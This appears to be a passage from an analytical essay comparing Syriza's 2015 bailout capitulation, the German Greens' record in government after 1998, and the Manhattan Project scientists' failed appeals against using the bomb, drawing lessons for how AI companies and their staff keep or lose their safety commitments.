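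Samaras (2025) writes in *From Protest to Paradox* that European authorities deliberately reduced the emergency loans, but the ECB's announcements show that it held the ceiling on them steady. The distinction made little difference to the banks, because banks that lose €1 billion a day in deposits and can borrow no more soon run out of cash. The ECB could say it was following its rules, and it could hardly lend without limit to banks whose main borrower might default. Still, the ceiling made Greece's payment system depend on an agreement with its creditors.

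### From the referendum to the agreement

On 5 July, 61.3% of voters rejected the creditors' terms. Two days later, Tsipras promised the other eurozone leaders that he would apply for a new loan with strict conditions, according to the Euro Summit conclusions.

Euro Summit (2015), issued on the morning of 13 July, required Greece to pass higher taxes, pension changes and near-automatic spending cuts by 15 July, before formal talks on the loan could begin. The government would have to agree relevant draft laws with the creditors before showing them to parliament. The leaders ruled out any cut in the face value of the debt, which had been Syriza's main demand, and offered, at most, more time to pay. They said that Greece needed €7 billion by 20 July, that reopening the banks depended on a quick decision, and that the risks of delay "remain fully with Greece".

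Greece did win a concession on state property. A draft published by the Greek newspaper Naftemporiki included the option of transferring €50 billion of public assets to a fund like one in Luxembourg. The final agreement put the fund in Greece under Greek management, though European institutions would supervise it.

The referendum gave Tsipras a mandate, but it could not oblige other governments to lend Greece more money, which their own voters opposed. A credible threat to leave the euro would have helped him, but the creditors were better prepared for a Greek exit than his government was. According to Tsipras's account of the ministers' meeting, reported by Proto Thema (2025), one minister supported the referendum while insisting that it was not a step towards a national currency. Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the European Commission, later said that the Commission had been preparing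 for a return of the drachma, according to Greek Reporter.

Tsipras and Yanis Varoufakis, his finance minister until the referendum, disagree about what Tsipras wanted from it, and both are protecting their reputations. Varoufakis claims in a memoir reviewed by Verfassungsblog (2017) that Tsipras called the vote hoping to lose it, which would have given him an excuse to sign. Tsipras defends the referendum in his own memoir as his decision.

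### What else Syriza could have done

By July every choice was bad, but several had been open earlier.

| Alternative | When it was open | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Warn voters that the creditors might close the banks | Before the January election | Syriza might have lost |
| Prepare a parallel means of payment, as Varoufakis proposed | February to July | It might have led to an unplanned exit from the euro |
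| Accept the creditors' offer without a referendum | June | It would have broken the main election promise |
| Leave the euro | July | Most Greeks opposed it, and hardship would have worsened for an unknown period |
| Resign and oppose the agreement | July to September | Other parties would have carried it out, without Syriza's social measures |

Brown thinks the creditors had so much leverage that even an experienced negotiating team could not have won better terms. That is persuasive about July but less so about the previous six months, because Samaras calls the final terms even harsher than the ones voters had rejected. The eurozone leaders also said that the past year's looser policies had worsened Greece's finances, though they had an interest in blaming Athens. An earlier compromise might have prevented the bank closures.

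Without Syriza, the previous government would probably have continued with the creditors' programme and avoided the confrontation. Syriza's effect on austerity was therefore small, and may have been harmful. Its effect on social policy was better. Between 2015 and 2019 it gave free health care to two million uninsured people, introduced a minimum income for the poor, and recognised same-sex partnerships. The creditors tolerated the first two because they cost little.

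### The split and what came after

Tsipras needed opposition votes to pass the agreement. Lafazanis and other rebels founded a new party, Popular Unity, which won less than the 3% needed to enter parliament in the September election. Syriza won again with 35.5%, on the lowest turnout since 1974. Thomeczek points out that Syriza's group in parliament was now more moderate simply because the radicals had left. Chessum adds in *Why left populism failed* (2025) that Syriza lost almost half its central committee and that its youth wing voted to dissolve itself.

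Miliband's theory does not explain the surrender in July. Ministers had been in office less than six months and were still fighting the officials whose views they were supposed to be absorbing. The threat to the banks is enough to explain it, and fits Luxemburg's argument about economic dependence much better.

After the bailout ended in 2018, Greece's government had more freedom, although it still had to run large budget surpluses. Brown argues that the leaders could have returned to a more radical programme after losing the 2019 election. Instead, they tried to win over moderate voters and politicians from Pasok, the old centre-left party, though no creditor required them to. By then Tsipras and a small group around him made most decisions, as Michels would have predicted, but Brown thinks the leaders chose moderation first and then shut out the members who might have resisted it.

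The strategy failed even electorally. Syriza's vote share fell from 31.5% in 2019 to 17.8% in June 2023, and the party has since broken up into several small parties, as SRF's *Griechischer Linkspopulist Tsipras kündigt Comeback an* reports. Tsipras launched a new party in May 2026. AP's *Former Greek anti-austerity leader Alexis Tsipras steps back into politics* (2026) reports that his supporters still credit him with averting a national disaster, while critics accuse him of betraying his voters.

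Based on Syriza's first two years in government, the political scientist Myrto Tsakatika thinks the party needed a clearer plan for changing how the Greek state worked, because the moral advantage of never having governed disappears soon after a party takes office.

### The German Greens after 1998

The German Greens grew out of the peace and anti-nuclear movements. In government, they compromised on pacifism but made progress against nuclear power. They won 6.7% of the vote in 1998 and joined a national government for the first time, as junior partners to Gerhard Schröder's Social Democrats. Their best-known politician, Joschka Fischer, became foreign minister.

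In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia over its treatment of Albanians in Kosovo, without authorisation from the UN Security Council. German aircraft took part, in the country's first combat operation since 1945. Non-violence was one of the Greens' founding principles, but Fischer supported the war. He argued that Germany's history obliged it to prevent mass murder as well as to avoid war. At a party conference in May, a protester threw a bag of paint at Fischer, bursting his eardrum. Delegates then backed the leadership by 444 votes to 318, calling for a temporary halt to the bombing rather than an end to it.

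Refusing to take part would probably have broken up the coalition after five months. But Fischer had changed his mind before the coalition formed. In 1995, after Bosnian Serb forces murdered thousands of men and boys at Srebrenica, he urged the Greens to reconsider their opposition to military intervention. His case supports Thomeczek's suspicion that moderation can come before power.

The Greens had wanted a rapid shutdown of nuclear power. Schröder insisted on an agreement with the electricity companies, partly to avoid paying them compensation, and the government and the companies reached one in June 2000. A law of 2002 banned new reactors and limited the output of existing ones to what they would produce in about 32 years of operation. Many Greens thought this far too slow, and only two reactors closed before the party left office in 2005.

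In 2010 Angela Merkel's government weakened the law by extending the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. It reversed course a few months later, after the Fukushima disaster, and set a final deadline close to the one implied by the original law. The last three reactors closed in April 2023. Fukushima prompted the reversal, but the law was still useful, because the Greens had already shown that a phase-out was workable and the companies had once agreed to it.

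If the Greens had stayed out, Schröder could have governed with the Free Democrats or the Christian Democrats, who both supported the Kosovo war and nuclear power. Germany would almost certainly still have joined the bombing, and it would probably not have passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power. By that comparison, the Greens compromised some of their principles by joining the government but changed German policy in the direction they wanted.

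### When a party kept a central aim

The Greens depended less on their opponents than Syriza did, though two countries cannot establish a general rule. The Greens did not need the electricity companies' money to stay in government, and the Social Democrats, who also wanted to end nuclear power, needed the Greens' votes for a majority. Syriza needed help from the creditors it opposed to keep the banks open, and it had little to offer them except repayment and little to threaten them with.

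The two parties also had different kinds of aims. Parliament could set dates and quantities for a nuclear phase-out, and the companies could spread the cost over decades. Cancelling most of Greece's debt required other countries to accept a large loss at once. The Greens also accepted a slower phase-out to keep the substance of their aim, while Syriza's leaders had told voters that they could end austerity almost immediately. Syriza's social measures were easier to achieve because it could pass them itself and its creditors did not object strongly.

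### How far the comparison with AI developers holds

The closest parallel is dependence on outside finance. OpenAI's board depended on Microsoft in 2023 much as Syriza's government depended on the ECB. Neither had prepared for what would happen when it used its formal authority. The danger is smaller for a developer with several competing suppliers and a large cash reserve. Greece's creditors, by contrast, negotiated as a bloc, and Greece had only days to find the money.

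Selection also works similarly in parties and AI companies. Syriza became more moderate when its radicals left, without anyone changing their mind, and departures from OpenAI removed many of the people most likely to resist its leaders. The risk Miliband described is harder to judge. Executives who spend their days with investors, customers and officials may come to share those people's assumptions, but nobody has tested this on AI companies as Tiratelli tested it on parties. Researchers could code successive versions of the companies' safety policies in the same way, though a dozen companies over a few years would give them far less data than Tiratelli had.

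The comparison is weaker on whether a new entrant displaces anyone. A country has one government, so a party that takes office keeps another out, whereas a new AI developer may only add to the competition. The defence that somebody else would hold the position anyway is therefore much stronger for a minister than for the founder of an AI laboratory.

Governing parties also answer to voters, unlike AI companies. Greeks could remove Syriza, and eventually did, whereas the public had no vote when Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause. Elections are an imperfect check, since Tsipras won an election two months after reversing his policy. But they give a party some authority to impose its aims on people who disagree, which a company's founders do not have.

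Parties can also legislate. The Greens' phase-out applied to every electricity company, including those that opposed it, and it remained in force after the party lost office until a later government openly changed it. A developer's safety policy covers only that developer, whose managers can rewrite it.

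## The atomic scientists and the use of the bomb

The physicists who proposed the first atomic bombs urged Britain and the United States to start work because they feared that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. Unlike AI companies, they did not own what they built, and they lacked a governing party's power to pass laws. By the end of 1944 it was fairly clear that Germany had no bomb, but nearly all of them kept working. In August 1945 the United States dropped two bombs on Japanese cities, although many of the scientists had asked it to try something else first.

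### The fear of a German bomb

In the summer of 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard arranged for Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt. Einstein (1939), in *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, warned that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible. He added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. He suggested that Roosevelt choose someone he trusted, perhaps in an unofficial role, to keep in touch with the physicists, help secure a supply of ore and raise money for experiments.

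Frisch and Peierls (1940), two refugee physicists in Birmingham, told the British government in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* that no shelter could protect large numbers of people from an atomic bomb, so the best response to a German bomb would be to threaten to use one in return. Separating the uranium needed for a bomb would take several months at best, so they argued that Britain should start at once rather than wait until it knew that Germany had succeeded, even if it never meant to attack anyone with the weapon. They thought the bomb might be unsuitable for Britain to use, because the wind would spread radioactive material and kill many civilians.

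This argument is hard to rebut when nobody knows what the rival is doing. Frisch and Peierls had no evidence that anyone in Germany had thought of the bomb, but the basic physics was public, so they had to allow for the possibility. They also badly underestimated the work. They expected a bomb to need about a pound of separated uranium, but the Hiroshima bomb contained about 140 pounds and took five more years and a vast industrial effort to build.

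The fear peaked in the middle of 1942, when the Americans moved from research to production. In June, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943. At about the same time, the German authorities decided that a bomb would take too much effort to justify a crash programme.

### Why nearly everyone stayed

British intelligence had concluded by the end of 1943 that the German bomb project was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, refused to rely on this while any doubt remained. In November 1944 the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, who was following the Allied armies across Europe looking for evidence of the German project, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon.

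Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Rotblat, in *Rotblat Account*, describes the reasons that colleagues gave for staying:

- The most common was curiosity. They wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test.
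- Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and planned to argue for control of it in peacetime.
- Others agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers if they took a stand alone.
- Most had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let other people decide how to use it.

Rotblat wrote this about 40 years later. According to Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown argues that the British partly pushed him out because having a Polish citizen on their team complicated relations with Groves. Both Brown's account and Rotblat's may be true. Rotblat's exit put no pressure on anyone, since the security staff forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving.

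Pressure of work helped keep the other scientists on the project. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb*, recalls that Richard Feynman admitted forgetting, in the race to finish, to think about why he had joined. The scientists also misunderstood the government's plans. IEER's *always the target* cites David Hawkins, the historian of Los Alamos, who said they had no idea that officials had apparently rejected Germany as a first target by May 1943. A committee that met that month favoured bombing a concentration of Japanese ships, partly because it thought the Japanese would learn less than the Germans from a bomb that failed to explode.

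The government had never shared the scientists' limited aim of deterring Germany. In March 1945 Groves agreed with the under secretary of war that Germany's defeat would end the race but not the need to continue. He also warned that abandoning the project would ruin the reputations of everyone who had authorised it. The bomb had become a weapon to use against Japan, and the scientists who had proposed it as a deterrent had no agreement that entitled them to object.

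### The appeals of 1944 and 1945

In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr made the first approach to heads of government, urging Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to consider sharing the technology with other countries, including the Soviet Union, to prepare for international control. Byers writes that Roosevelt listened sympathetically but Churchill angrily refused, and in September the two leaders rejected the idea. Einstein then suggested that scientists contact leading colleagues abroad themselves, but Bohr thought they should obey the secrecy rules.

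Szilard tried next, writing a memo for Roosevelt in March 1945 about the dangers that atomic bombs would pose to American cities after the war. Einstein wrote to the president asking him to see Szilard, but Roosevelt died on 12 April with the letter unopened on his desk. Szilard then met James Byrnes, soon to be President Truman's secretary of state, who thought the bomb would make the Soviet Union more manageable. Byrnes refused to pass on the memo, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

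By then the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, had set up the Interim Committee, a small group of officials and scientific administrators, to advise on atomic policy. On 1 June it recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

Ten days later, seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory disagreed in *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They argued that an early surprise attack would be a mistake whether or not the world could agree to control atomic weapons. If an agreement was possible, a surprise attack would destroy the trust it required, so the United States should instead explode a bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations. If no agreement was possible, an arms race would start as soon as other countries knew that the bomb worked, so the United States should keep its secret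 for longer to extend its lead. The scientists allowed that the United States might still use the bomb on Japan after a demonstration, if the United Nations and the American public approved.

They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome America's head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

James Franck, the German-born Nobel laureate who chaired the group, took the report to Washington on 12 June. The Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017) says that an aide falsely told him Stimson was out of town, so Franck left it with an assistant. Nobody knows whether Stimson read it. Compton attached a note criticising the report for failing to mention the lives the bomb would save. His criticism was wrong, because Franck and his colleagues had written that the loss of international trust might outweigh the saving of American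 lives.

The Interim Committee had four scientific advisers: Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. According to the Nuclear Museum, they were appointed partly to calm discontented scientists. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons, June 16, 1945*, they acknowledged that their colleagues disagreed with one another. But they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also advised telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it and inviting suggestions for cooperation.

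The committee agreed on 21 June that a demonstration would not work. According to a US government history from OSTI, it reduced the advice about other countries to a suggestion that Truman mention a new kind of weapon at his coming meeting with Stalin. The committee therefore accepted much less of what the advisers newly proposed than of the advice that matched a decision it had already made.

### Szilard's petition

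On 3 July Szilard began circulating a petition that asked Truman not to use atomic bombs at all in the current phase of the war. It got 59 signatures in Chicago, and he then softened it to attract more. The revised version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed peace terms and refused them. Szilard and 69 others at the Chicago laboratory signed it.

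At other sites, support for the petition depended on who was in charge. The Nuclear Museum counts 67 signatures at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that produced enriched uranium, where the army stopped the petition from circulating. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded Edward Teller not to collect signatures, telling him that scientists should not apply that kind of political pressure. Teller later said he was ashamed to have listened.

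Szilard had to send the petition through official channels. He gave it to Compton, who passed it to Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. Groves held it until August, when Stimson's assistant filed it as secret. Neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before the bomb fell on Hiroshima.

Compton also asked for a poll of the Chicago scientists that July. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, gave him these results:

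| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
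| Keep the bomb secret and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

An official could have quoted the poll in support of almost any policy. About 85% of respondents wanted something short of immediate full use, but only 13% wanted to rule out military use. The most popular answer, a "military demonstration in Japan", was also ambiguous, because it could mean an explosion over open water or an attack on a naval base.

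### Why the appeals failed

The Interim Committee had made its recommendation before Franck's group began writing its report, and the people who carried the scientists' messages disagreed with them. Eugene Rabinowitch, the report's main author, remembered feeling that "a kind of soundproof wall" surrounded the scientists. Secrecy kept them from appealing to the public or Congress and limited how many of their colleagues knew enough to sign anything.

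The Chicago scientists also had little work left to withhold. The project had needed their skill most between 1942 and 1944, when fear of Germany discouraged them from setting conditions. By 1945 their laboratory had solved most of its main problems, which gave them time to think about the bomb's use but also meant that Groves could manage without them. He still needed the scientists at Los Alamos, but they were too busy to organise, and their director opposed the petition.

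If most of the scientists at Los Alamos had threatened to leave with Rotblat, they might have delayed the bomb by months. That could have mattered, because America did not plan to invade Japan until November 1945. The US Strategic Bombing Survey, an official post-war study, concluded that Japan would probably have surrendered before then, even without atomic bombs, an invasion or a Soviet declaration of war. Historians still dispute this conclusion. A strike would have required the scientists to agree that the work was wrong, and the poll suggests that most of them did not.

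Groves made dissent risky too. On 4 July, while the petition was circulating, he wrote to Churchill's scientific adviser seeking evidence against Szilard (Groves, 1945, *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*). Someone later drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and gave the dates when many of them left the project. The researcher Gene Dannen infers that officials used the lists to retaliate.

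### The campaign for civilian control

Hiroshima made the physicists famous, and the end of the war let them speak in public. In October 1945 Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson gave them something to oppose when they introduced a War Department bill to create a powerful atomic energy commission on which serving officers could sit, with severe penalties for breaking secrecy. Two War Department lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, had drafted it. *Notes of the Interim Committee Meeting* (1945) lists both men as present on 19 July, two days after the date on Szilard's petition. Officials were already planning for the post-war years while the scientists waited for an answer about using the bomb on Japan.

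May tried to limit hearings on the bill to one day. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence supported the bill, but younger scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos did not. They formed associations, visited members of Congress and gave talks and interviews across the country. Rabinowitch and the physicist John Simpson argued in *Life* magazine that scientists had a duty to warn the public. They also helped found the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a journal that published a censored version of the Franck Report in May 1946. The report was far more useful to the scientists once the public could read it. The Bulletin's *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* (2016) calls the report the seminal document on nuclear arms control.

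Truman withdrew his support for the War Department's May–Johnson bill, and Senator Brien McMahon introduced the bill that became the Atomic Energy Act. The act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, gave control of atomic energy to five civilian commissioners. Without the scientists' campaign, Congress would probably have passed something close to the May–Johnson bill in autumn 1945. The scientists succeeded because they could now address voters, and because many politicians already preferred civilian control and gave up little by supporting it.

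The act changed who controlled the bomb more than it changed policy. It kept strict secrecy, allowed the death penalty for some kinds of atomic espionage and gave the armed forces a formal liaison committee. Under civilian control, the American stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 1,000 by the end of 1953.

### International control and Oppenheimer's clearance

The scientists did not get international control of atomic weapons, which Bohr and Franck had wanted most. Oppenheimer largely shaped a government report of March 1946 that proposed an international authority to own the world's uranium mines and the plants that could make bomb material. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations in June, added automatic punishments that no country could veto. The Soviet Union wanted America to give up its bombs first, and the plan had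 effectively failed by the end of the year.

A demonstration in 1945 might have left more goodwill, but it probably would not have prevented the arms race. Stalin already had his own programme and spies inside the Manhattan Project. The scientists' public standing had helped them change an American law, but it gave them no power over the Soviet government.

Those who stayed on as government advisers had influence only while officials wanted their advice. In 1949 a committee chaired by Oppenheimer advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. Three months later Truman ordered work on it to continue. In June 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that the scientists had campaigned for, voted four to one to deny Oppenheimer access to secret information. It cited his character and his past associations with communists, most of which the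 army had known about when it hired him.

A letter that resurfaced at Oppenheimer's hearing helps explain the change. Groves wrote to the new commission in 1946 that he had cleared some people despite doubts about their loyalty because the project needed their knowledge, and that he no longer saw a reason to keep them. Wellerstein thinks the letter did not refer to Oppenheimer, but it describes how the government's tolerance shrank once the bomb worked.

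### How far AI developers resemble the scientists

Oppenheimer's panel wrote in 1945 that scientists had "no proprietary rights" in atomic energy. The founders of AI companies do have such rights in their models, so Anthropic could restrict Mythos and delay its next model without military approval. A government can still punish a supplier that refuses its terms, as the Pentagon did, but it cannot simply take the finished product as the army did in 1945.

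Most employees of AI companies are closer to the position of the Chicago scientists. Alex Turner's proposal for limits on Google's Pentagon contract went up through senior managers, and Google signed before anyone acted on it, much as Szilard's petition sat with Groves. But AI researchers, unlike Rotblat, can take their skills to a competitor. This gives them more bargaining power as a group, although if they protest by starting a new frontier company, they may speed up the race they object to.

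Owning the technology also creates reasons to continue. Franck and colleagues expected people to argue that taxpayers had spent too much on the bomb to leave it unused, and replied that the public would understand keeping a weapon for emergencies. Investors are less likely to accept an AI company holding back a model on the same grounds. Most of the scientists kept working on the bomb after their original reason for building it had gone, even though they had no shares or customers to lose.

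The scientists' reason for building the bomb could also stop applying, because they feared only Germany, and Allied troops could search its laboratories. An AI company that builds because others might be careless has several rivals and can always expect more, so it may never reach a point like December 1944, when its original reason clearly no longer applies.

AI researchers' skills may give them influence for longer than the physicists' skills did, because a company needs its staff to build each new model. But as AI takes over more of the research, employees who object could become easier to ignore, as the Chicago scientists did after they had largely finished their part of the work.
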